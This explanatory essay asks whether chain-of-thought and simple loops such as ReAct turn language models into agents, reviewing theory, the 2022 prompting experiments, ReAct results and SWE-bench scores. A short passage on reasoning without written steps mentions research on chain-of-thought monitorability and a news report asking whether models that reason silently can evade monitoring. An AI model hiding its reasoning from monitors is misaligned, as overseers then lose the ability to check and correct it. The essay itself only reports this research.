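# Can chain-of-thought prompting and step-by-step training turn a language model into an agent, and how far does the model's capability limit the result?

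## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Many of the agents that now write software, browse the web or handle customer service consist of a language model and some surrounding code, which can be quite short.

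Some researchers claim that a short program can turn any sufficiently capable language model into an agent. The model reasons in writing, which researchers call chain-of-thought, while the program asks it for a next action, carries the action out, shows it the result and asks again. On this view, how good the agent is depends mostly on how good the model is, so every advance in language models also improves agents, whether or not anyone set out to build one. The role of further training is contested, and Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) set off a dispute about it between him and Oliver Habryka.

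### Models and their training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software has converted into numbers. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Running a trained model like this is called inference, and it doesn't change the model.

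Developers make these models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, says this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add a second question, because lists of questions are also common on the internet.

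Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the outputs that earned a reward. For maths and code, a computer can often check the output and assign the reward automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation during use, and less from model size alone. The model inside a commercial agent is therefore a base model with a great deal of further training, and the meaning of the claim depends on whether "language model" refers to the base model or the post-trained one.

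A chain-of-thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it gives an answer or takes an action. The same report illustrates it with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately said "sugar cube", while one that first reasoned through the riddle line by line considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Users can get an ordinary model to write out its reasoning by asking for it. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought without being asked. Writing out the reasoning helps, roughly, because the model can build each step on the previous one.

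### One task, done twice

Suppose a test fails in a small web shop's software. The test places an order for 100 euros with 7% sales tax. The total should be 107 euros, but the program returns 170.

A programmer pastes the test, the error message and the function that adds up orders into a chat window and asks for a fix. A model that answers at once may well rewrite the function, since that is the only code in the prompt. A model that first writes out a chain of thought can do better. It writes that the tax came to 70 instead of 7, so the rate must be ten times too large, and that the function only multiplies by a rate defined in another file. This reasoning is correct, but the model can't go further because the other file isn't in the prompt, so the programmer is left with a good guess about where to look.

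The same model can also run inside a program that can execute commands on the programmer's computer. The prompt describes the task and lists the available tools. The model first outputs a request to run the test. The program runs it and adds the result, 170 where 107 was expected, to the prompt. The model writes the same reasoning as before and requests a search of the project for the tax rate. The search finds a line in a settings file that gives the rate as 0.7. The model requests a change to 0.07 and then another run of the tests, which pass. It writes a closing message and the program stops. The whole process takes four actions and five calls to the model. The chain-of-thought does the same job in both cases, but the loop also lets the model find the settings file and check that the fix worked.

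Real coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, have this structure. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that every call to the model yields either a final response or a request for a tool. If the model requests a tool, the program executes the request, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Each prompt includes the whole earlier exchange, so it grows with every step, and a long run can fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call. To avoid this, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

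The program around the model is the scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness". It supplies the prompts and tools, carries out the actions and returns the results. The agent is the model and the scaffold together. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its thoughts, actions and observations in order.

### Two senses of "agentic"

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic language models as ones that reason, act and interact. It contrasts passive models, which produce output only in response to specific input, with agents, which have some autonomy.

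It is hard to say how much autonomy a model needs to count as an agent. The model in the web shop was an agent in a thin sense. It used tools over several steps to do a task that somebody else had set, and stopped when the task was done. An agent in a thick sense has goals of its own, which persist from one task to the next and stay the same when someone rephrases the instructions.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that language model agents qualify as agents in the thick sense. A normal agent, they argue, is something an observer can pick out from its surroundings, follow through time and recognise on another occasion, and its descriptions and actions do not contradict one another. A language model retains nothing between calls. It also samples its output at random, and small changes in a prompt's wording can change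 what it does. In the web shop example, the model had no memory of the failed test when it requested the search. The scaffold had put the test result in the prompt, and if it had put something else there, the "agent" would have had a different past.

This is a serious objection to calling such a system an agent in the thick sense. It has less force against the thin sense, since a system can use a transcript to keep track of a bug. The randomness still matters, because an agent that fixes a bug on one attempt may fail on the next, but researchers can measure that by repeating the task. Agent benchmarks score how well a system does an assigned task, so they provide evidence about agency in the thin sense. A high score is not evidence that the system has goals of its own.

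### SWE-bench Verified

Several studies relevant to the claim use the same test, SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, and software developers checked the reports by hand, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The agent receives a report and the project's code and has to edit the code to fix the problem. The grader then runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and pass after it, and the others check that nothing else broke.

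Scores on SWE-bench Verified need careful interpretation. By September 2026 the best model had reached 97.0%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that tests models. Vals AI had by then stopped running the benchmark on new models, and OpenAI had stopped using it in February. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found that flaws made 59.4% of these problems extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

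Those figures are hard to reconcile with a score of 97%. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, yet a model that scores 97% fails only 15. Either the reviewers were too pessimistic or the best models had some help from what they saw in training, and probably both are true to some degree. Passing the tests also doesn't mean a fix is good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR, which evaluates AI systems, does not treat this as a fundamental limit on the models, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The benchmark is still useful for telling a weak agent from a good one, but not much use for ranking two very good ones.

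### The claim in three parts

The claim bundles together three statements, and each could be true without the others:

1. A loop around the model is enough to make it an agent.
2. Benefiting from chain-of-thought marks the models for which this works.
3. The underlying model's capability mainly determines how well the agent performs.

A simple argument for part 1 starts with a system that only answers questions, but answers them perfectly. A person or program gives it a list of tools and asks which action would best serve some goal, then carries out the action, reports what happened and asks again. The system still only answers questions, but the whole arrangement pursues the goal. This argument seems right for a perfect answerer. Real models make mistakes, and how many they can make before the loop stops working is an open question.

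The claim becomes empty if success as an agent is the only evidence that a model is "sufficiently capable", because any model that fails in the loop can then be called not capable enough, and no failure could count against the claim. It becomes testable if capability is measured beforehand, on tests that involve no actions, and the results are used to predict which models will work as agents. "Loop" also needs a strict definition, because a scaffold that gives hints for each task or dictates the order of the steps does part of the model's work, and with enough such help almost any model would pass.

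Under these definitions, a model would be evidence against part 1 if it did well on tests without actions, failed in every plain loop, and started to work only after training on trajectories. Base models are the natural place to look for one. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* that base models in standard scaffolds often produce malformed runs. The same models solved real tasks once the researchers gave them the first few steps of another model's trajectory and allowed a brief hint when they got stuck. Whether that supports part 1 depends on whether those first steps count as part of the loop.

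A loop can also turn a model into an agent but make its results worse. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports how SWE-agent-LM-32B, a model fine-tuned for agent work, performed at writing individual methods in a large Python project. The model scored 66.57 when it answered directly, 39.62 with ten steps in a scaffold, and 63.51 with 75 steps. A smaller version of the model improved from 5.85 without the scaffold to 24.51 with it. These results don't refute part 1, which is only that the model becomes an agent, but people who make the claim usually also mean that its results improve.

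Part 2 would fail if some models gained a lot from chain-of-thought but still did very badly in the loop, or if models that gained nothing from it worked well there. Finding the two together would not prove much, because stronger models may be better at both, in which case benefiting from chain-of-thought would be a sign of general strength with no special connection to acting. A fairer test would compare models that differ in how much written reasoning helps them but have similar general capability, meaning the common factor in a model's scores across many different benchmarks. If every current model benefits from chain-of-thought, that benefit can't be used to tell which models will work as agents.

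Evidence against part 3 would be a single model's score varying as much between scaffolds as scores vary between models. Early results fit that pattern. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier relative of the Verified set, with an early scaffold that retrieved text for the prompt, and 28.3% with a better one. The gap is narrower for later models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 64.9% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and 72.7% in its developer's own scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent is among the plainest scaffolds. SWE-bench's developers describe it as a simple ReAct loop, which alternates reasoning and action, with only a command line. Vals AI ran nearly all of its 88 entries through the same scaffold, and scores ranged from 7.8% for Command A to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5.

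Scores differ by 8 points between scaffolds and by 89 between models, but this comparison overstates the support for part 3, because the 88 entries include weak and old models, while the scaffolds for Claude Sonnet 4 were all competent. The Vals AI table also doesn't show why the models differ. Some of the gap may come from general capability, and some from certain developers training their models harder on this kind of work. If training on agent tasks counts as part of "the underlying model's capability", part 3 is close to true by definition. It is a real prediction only if capability means general capability, measured on something other than the agent tasks.

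## How writing out intermediate steps helps a model, and which models benefit

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a neural network made of a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every position in the text access to information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes that information. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. Most models have a fixed number of layers, so one pass allows the same number of consecutive steps for a trivial question as for a hard one.

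A longer prompt gives the model more computation, but the extra work happens in parallel, at different positions in the text. This helps little when each step needs the result of the one before, because within a single pass, later layers can't send results back to earlier ones. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit. The software adds each new token to the input, so the next pass can start from that result and use all the layers again.

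### Following a ball through ten swaps

Suppose a ball is under the third of five cups, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 4, 1 and 2, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, 1 and 2, and finally 2 and 4. Where does the ball end up?

A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap produces 1, 1, 4, 3, 3, 5, 5, 1, 2, 4, so the answer is the fourth cup. Each step is easy because it depends only on the previous position and one swap. A model that has to answer at once has no written positions to use, and it can't work out what the tenth swap does to the ball without knowing where the ball was after the ninth.

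The model could take a shortcut by working out the combined effect of the first two swaps, of the next two and so on, then merging those five results in pairs until one is left. That takes four rounds instead of ten. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, so a long enough list is too much for any fixed number of layers. A large model could in principle handle ten swaps this way, but it would have to have learned the shortcut, whereas the written method needs only the rule for a single swap.

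Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers from scratch on a task of this kind, combining a series of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the score for guessing at random between 1 and 5. With written steps, the models solved the task once they had a small minimum number of layers. On another task, adding up a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, shallow models could handle lists of a reasonable length without written steps. The order of the numbers doesn't matter in that task, so a network can do much of the work in parallel.

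Writing out the steps helped these models at least partly by making earlier results available as input. Better training data could also explain some of the benefit, since each example showed how to reach the answer. To test this, the researchers trained a second set of models to predict the same intermediate results without ever receiving them as input. On the three tasks that resist parallel computation, this second set always did worse than the models that wrote their steps.

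### What the proofs establish

Theorists have proved general versions of this point. They study which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and how this changes with the number of tokens it may write before answering. Without any written steps, a transformer is roughly a circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that essentially all known results limit such transformers to problems in TC⁰, the class that very wide circuits can solve with the same small number of layers, however long the input gets.

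Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different numbers of intermediate steps add to a transformer's expressive power. The table gives their results, with the number of steps for a 1,000-token input as an example.

| Written steps allowed | For 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems inside TC⁰ |
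| Logarithmic in the input length | About 10 | Slightly more at best |
| Linear in the input length | About 1,000 | Also tasks that follow a state through the whole input, like the cups |
| Polynomial in the input length | For example, 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Most everyday algorithms meet this condition. A short chain of thought, by contrast, adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

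The proof by Li and colleagues illustrates why longer chains are powerful. A circuit of simple gates can represent any computation on inputs of a fixed size. Each gate combines two earlier values with AND or OR, or flips one value with NOT. The transformer in the proof writes one token per gate. Attention fetches the values that the gate needs, the small network combines them, and the new token records the result for later gates. A circuit with T gates therefore takes about T tokens, however deep it is. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a similar result for particular mathematical tasks, which a transformer of constant size can solve by writing out a derivation in ordinary mathematical notation.

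The limits on transformers that write no intermediate steps depend on conjectures in complexity theory that were unproved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. Their constructions also use an idealised transformer, whose attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects and ignores all others, and whose layers rescale their inputs in a slightly unusual way. The results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't settle what a given model can do with ten swaps or fifty. A proof that suitable weights exist also doesn't guarantee that training will find them, so experiments are needed to find out which real models benefit from writing out steps.

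### The experiments of 2022

Those experiments came before most of the theory. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) started from few-shot prompting, a common technique in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question. These examples normally consist of questions and answers, but the researchers added two or three plain sentences of reasoning before the answer in each of eight examples. They did not train the models further.

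They tested chain-of-thought prompting on five families of models, ranging from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters (weights). Much of the testing used GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems. The largest model, Google's PaLM, improved its GSM8K score from 17.9% to 56.9%, according to figures in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). The gains were largest on hard problems and tiny or negative on problems that took a single step.

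Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models tended to answer worse when given the worked examples, and they produced what Wei and colleagues call "fluent but illogical" chains of thought.

The researchers also changed the prompts to find out why the method worked. In one version, the model wrote a row of dots about as long as the equation the problem required, then answered. In another, it gave its reasoning after the answer. Neither version did much better than answering directly. Both results fit the mechanism above, since a dot doesn't record an intermediate result and reasoning that comes after the answer can't influence it. A third version, in which the model wrote only an equation before answering, helped with problems of one or two steps but not much with GSM8K, probably because the hard part there was turning the story into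 an equation.

The researchers read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, and found it sound in all but two cases. Of 50 wrong answers, 23 had reasoning that was almost right, with an arithmetic error or one missing step. The other 27 had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

Kojima and colleagues then showed that the examples weren't necessary. They added the phrase "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. A second prompt contained the question and the model's reasoning, and asked for the final answer. The procedure is already a tiny scaffold, because a program feeds the model's own output back to it. These are the results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, in percent, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems:

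| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Trigger phrase, no examples | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

A five-word phrase helped far more than eight solved examples that showed no reasoning. So the model could already reason in steps, but the ordinary prompt didn't lead it to. The phrase also raised the score from 31.3% to 52.4% on tracking three shuffled objects, a task much like the cups. It didn't help with common-sense questions, and on one such benchmark the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

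The same phrase raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, even though PaLM, unlike text-davinci-002, was a base model with no post-training. Pretraining alone had evidently given it most of what it needed to reason in writing. This favours the view that further training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, at least for reasoning. The experiment didn't test acting, so it doesn't show whether the same is true there.

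### What has changed since

The threshold of 100 billion parameters no longer holds, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. In January 2025, DeepSeek released models trained this way, the smallest with only 1.5 billion parameters. The threshold reflected how developers trained models in 2022. A small model may still be unable to discover good reasoning by itself, but it can learn to write it from good examples.

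Asking a model to think step by step also helps much less than it used to. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested newer models with and without this instruction. Models without special training in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers varied more. Reasoning models improved only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without being asked, so prompting them for one adds little. That small gain doesn't show how much they depend on written reasoning, which has to be measured by comparing the same model with and without it.

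How much the reasoning helps also depends heavily on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combines an analysis of more than 100 earlier papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought helped a great deal in maths and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions on many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. Most of these models predate the current reasoning models, so the exact pattern may have shifted. Still, the pattern fits the mechanism, since a proof takes many steps that build on each other, while a question about a historical date only requires recalling one fact.

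Programming probably belongs with maths and logic here, because following a variable's value through code is much like following the ball through the swaps.

In the same study, much of the gain from chain-of-thought came from carrying out symbolic steps correctly, such as the individual operations of a calculation, and the models still did worse than a symbolic solver, a program built for that job. An agent can usually run such a program, so it can hand over some of the work for which chain-of-thought is most useful. It still has to decide what to do next, and there is weaker evidence that chain-of-thought helps a lot with that. In the web shop example, a calculator could have done the arithmetic on the tax rate, but the agent would still have had to decide to search the other files.

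### Reasoning without written steps

Some findings suggest that models need written steps less than these experiments imply. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, start from evidence that a model's internal states contain information about later reasoning before the model writes it. If the model has already computed its answer, the written steps may mostly report that answer rather than help produce it. This probably happens with easy questions. But Xu and colleagues also describe explicit steps as crucial for tasks that combine several operations, as the five cups task does.

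The experiment with the dots also gives a different result with newer models. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, before the answer. The difference is too large to be chance. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler, so the result shows that newer models have learned to use extra positions in the text for computation.

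Filler gives the model more room to work in parallel, but unlike a written step, it doesn't carry a result from the model's last layer back to its first. A model that needs the ball's position after the ninth swap will not get it from a list of unrelated numbers. The six-point improvement is also much smaller than the gains in the 2022 experiments, although those used different models and problems.

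The UK AI Security Institute found in tests that by late 2026 models could solve considerably harder maths problems without any visible working than earlier models could, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This ability appears to come largely from pretraining. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that it improves as base models get better at predicting text, and also with some changes to a model's architecture.

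One such change, looping, affects the argument about fixed depth. A looped transformer sends its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token, so it can take more consecutive steps without writing them out. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, according to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026). If the number of loops is limited, a long enough chain of dependent steps will still exceed what the model can do without writing. But that limit can be much higher than it is without looping, and many everyday problems may already fall within it.

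### Chain-of-thought as a test for future agents

Part 2 of the claim was that the models that benefit from chain-of-thought are the ones a loop can turn into agents. There is a decent argument for this. To gain from written reasoning, a model has to build sensibly on its own earlier output. It has to do the same in an action loop, where that output is mixed with the results of its actions. A model that writes fluent nonsense about a maths problem would presumably choose its actions badly too.

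This test would have been usable in 2022, when it separated a few very large models from the rest, although parameter count would have picked out much the same group. It separates much less today. If a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters can gain from written reasoning, most models that anyone would consider using as an agent probably can too. These small models are useful for checking part 2, because distillation can make them good at written maths without giving them a large model's broad knowledge. If they turn out to be poor agents, then benefiting from chain-of-thought is not what makes a model a good agent.

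The size of the gain from writing out steps is a poor test of how well a model would work as an agent. Text-davinci-002 gained 61 points on MultiArith. A model that already solves 95% of those problems without writing out steps can gain at most 5 points, yet it is surely the better candidate for an agent. As models become able to solve more problems in a single pass, the gain on any given benchmark shrinks first for the strongest models. A useful comparison would need problems too long for any of the models to solve without writing out steps.

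Part 2 is more plausible as a minimum requirement. A model that can't use its own written steps will probably fail in a loop, but a model that can use them still has more to learn before it can act. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the request is to bring someone something that isn't a fruit. The model chooses an energy bar in its reasoning and answers with a list of five commands, from finding the bar to signaling that the task is done. It writes the whole list before any command is carried out, so it can't change the plan if there is no energy bar in the kitchen.

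## The loop that turns written steps into actions

A system can avoid committing to a fixed list of commands by carrying out each one before the model writes the next. The best-known version is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting". Many current agents still use this loop.

### Thoughts and actions

The formal description comes from reinforcement learning. At each step the agent has a context, which contains every observation and action so far:

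c_t = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t)

Here o stands for an observation, a for an action and t for the current step. The agent picks its next action from a set A. In a household text game, A contains commands such as "open cupboard 1". The policy, π(a_t | c_t), gives the probability of each action in context c_t.

Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. The model can now either issue a command or write a thought, and these change the context in different ways:

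- After a thought, the new context is the old one plus the thought.
- After an action, the new context is the old one plus the action and the observation that came back.

A thought changes nothing in the house, so no observation follows it, but it stores an intermediate result that the model can use later, like the written positions of the ball under the cups. An action can reveal a fact that the model couldn't get by reasoning alone, such as what is in the cupboard.

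L has no limit, so an agent learning from scratch by trial and error would have endless thoughts to try, nearly all of them gibberish. Yao and colleagues point out that learning in the enlarged space takes strong prior knowledge of language. A language model gets that knowledge from pretraining, which helps explain why the idea became practical only with large language models.

Here is an invented run for the request from Wei and colleagues, to bring something that isn't a fruit:

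| Type | Text added to the context |
|---|---|
| Thought | An energy bar would do. The cupboard is the likeliest place. |
| Action | open cupboard 1 |
| Observation | Cupboard 1 contains a mug and a box of tea bags. |
| Thought | No energy bar here. Any other snack is fine, so the counter is worth a look. |
| Action | go to counter 1 |
| Observation | On counter 1 there is an apple and a bag of crisps. |
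| Thought | An apple is a fruit, so it has to be the crisps. |
| Action | take crisps from counter 1 |
| Observation | You pick up the crisps. |
| Action | give crisps to user |

The program that runs this loop needs only a few lines:

```
context = instructions + solved examples + task
repeat up to max_steps times:
    output = model(context)
    context = context + output
    if output is a thought:
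        continue
    if output ends the task:
        return output
    observation = execute(output)
    context = context + observation
return "out of steps"
```

The program has to tell thoughts from commands, so in the household game that Yao and colleagues used, a thought starts with the word "think". The step limit is necessary because the model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions over and over.

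Reasoning models have changed the loop slightly. According to *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026), the model usually writes a chain of thought at every turn, then either calls a tool or gives its final response. In the household game, by contrast, the model chose when to write a thought and often took several actions without one.

### The ReAct experiments

Yao and colleagues ran the loop with the largest version of PaLM, the base model whose maths scores had risen so much with "Let's think step by step". They did not train it for the main experiments. Two of their four tasks used Wikipedia. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that require information from two or more articles, and in FEVER, it judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. For these tasks, the model could use commands to fetch the first five sentences of an article, find the next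 sentence that contains a given phrase, or submit an answer. The researchers deliberately made the search tool weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look up.

The other two tasks required longer sequences of decisions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, where the agent has to find objects and clean, heat or move them. An expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. A typical instruction is to find a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than 140 dollars.

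Each prompt contained between one and six solved examples, which people had written out by hand with the thoughts included. Yao and colleagues then made simpler prompts by deleting parts of these examples. Without the actions and observations, the examples demonstrated only reasoning, and without the thoughts they demonstrated only acting. These are the success rates in percent, with the best of several prompts for ALFWorld:

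| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Reasoning and acting | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

On HotpotQA, the full loop did slightly worse than answering from memory. To find out why, the researchers read 200 runs, half with the loop and half with reasoning only. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning only and for none with the loop. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of the loop's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning only, and in another 23% of the loop's failures the Wikipedia search had returned nothing useful.

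Combining the methods gave the best prompting results on these two tasks. On HotpotQA, the program ran the loop first and took a majority vote among 21 chains of thought if the loop found no answer within a few steps, which raised the score to 35.1%. On FEVER, starting with the vote and switching to the loop when the vote was split worked better, with a score of 64.6%. Systems trained specifically for these tasks still scored much higher, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

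The loop's advantage is much clearer on longer tasks. On ALFWorld, even the worst of six ReAct prompts (48%) beat the best prompt without thoughts (45%). An earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task reached 37%. Without thoughts, the model often failed to split the goal into parts or lost track of what it had already done.

The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. When the thoughts could only restate what the agent saw and what remained to be done, the best score dropped from 71% to 53%. The agent made mistakes about which part of the task came next and struggled to guess where an object might be. On WebShop, ReAct beat both acting alone and two trained agents, but human experts did much better, at 59.6%.

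The smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct prompts than with any of the three simpler kinds. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning both to reason and to act from a handful of examples. When they fine-tuned both models on 3,000 trajectories from ReAct prompting that had ended in correct answers, ReAct became the best of the four methods. The fine-tuned 8-billion model outperformed the 62-billion model with any of the prompts, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model outperformed the 540-billion model with any of them. Training the small models on answers alone helped much less, probably because the trajectories taught them how to look up facts instead of the facts themselves.

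This result comes close to being evidence against part 1, the claim that a loop is enough, because the small models failed in the loop until they were trained on trajectories. But they were also weak at written reasoning, so defenders of the claim can fairly say that they weren't capable enough for the loop to work. The result is a bigger problem for part 3, since a little training made up for a roughly ninefold difference in size. However, the training examples came from the single benchmark used for testing, so the result doesn't show that the small models became good agents in general.

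### How much work the thoughts do

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the thoughts explained the ALFWorld results. They noticed that the two solved examples in each prompt always showed the same type of task as the one the model had to solve. If the task was to heat something, both examples showed how to heat something. The model might be copying the examples and changing the names, in which case the thoughts would contribute nothing to the results.

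They kept the loop and changed the examples, in three respects:

- **Position of the thoughts.** They merged the thoughts in each example into a single plan at the start.
- **Content of the thoughts.** They replaced the thoughts with an empty encouragement to breathe deeply and work step by step, reversed the order of the sentences, or added failed commands to the example.
- **Similarity of the examples.** They replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, so that a cabinet became a cupboard, or took the examples from a different type of task.

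The later journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added prompts with no thoughts. The main ALFWorld results are below, in percent. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version, and the Claude model is Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | Empty thoughts | Synonyms | Examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
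| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

The last column shows that every model's performance collapsed when both examples came from another type of task, even though the house, its rules and most of the commands stayed the same. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting the examples, with little ability to generalise.

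Part of this result may be due to missing commands, because the prompts taught the commands mainly through the examples. For a heating task, the substitute examples showed how to put an object somewhere, so the model may never have seen the command for heating. A person who had to guess the exact wording might fail too. But two extra tests with GPT-3.5-Instruct are harder to explain this way, because the examples contained every command that the task needed. When the examples showed how to put one object in a place and the task was to put two objects there, the success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When the examples showed heating, which includes all the steps for putting an object somewhere, the success rate at simply putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0%. This model's success clearly depended heavily on how similar the examples were to the task.

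The evidence that the thoughts don't matter is weaker. GPT-4 did far better without them, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did somewhat better. The other two models did better with ReAct than without thoughts, and both got worse when the thoughts were empty. Claude Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30%, below its score with no thoughts, which would be unexpected if the content of the thoughts made no difference. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 60 games each, so a score of 40% is uncertain by about 12 points either way, but Claude Opus's 27-point drop is probably not due to chance.

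Moving the thoughts to the start of the run helped all three OpenAI models. This is evidence against mixing thoughts with actions, but not against written reasoning, because the model still wrote a plan before it acted. Bhambri and colleagues note that the change was possible only because nothing in the ALFWorld house moves unless the agent moves it. An agent that fixes software often can't write a useful plan until it has seen the first error message.

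Some of the failures also had little to do with thinking. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrote justifications in front of its commands, which kept the program from reading the commands. GPT-3.5-Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an invalid command, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so about 80% of the time. The WebShop results are even less informative, since all the newer models scored 8% or lower with every prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original experiments. GPT-4 attempted only 50 of the shopping tasks, and succeeded at four (8%) without thoughts and two (4%) with them. Nobody can rerun the original PaLM experiments, because Google has retired the model.

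The critique is right about the examples but only half right about the thoughts. The examples matter more to the claim that a plain loop is enough, because two solved examples of exactly the right kind are a substantial hint. PaLM's 71% on ALFWorld is therefore weak evidence for that claim. Recent results have less of this problem, because current scaffolds usually describe the available tools instead of showing solved examples.

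### Agents with thinking switched on and off

Many recent models have a setting that turns long chain of thought on or off. Changing this setting is a cleaner test than editing the examples in a prompt, because the model, tools and tasks stay the same.

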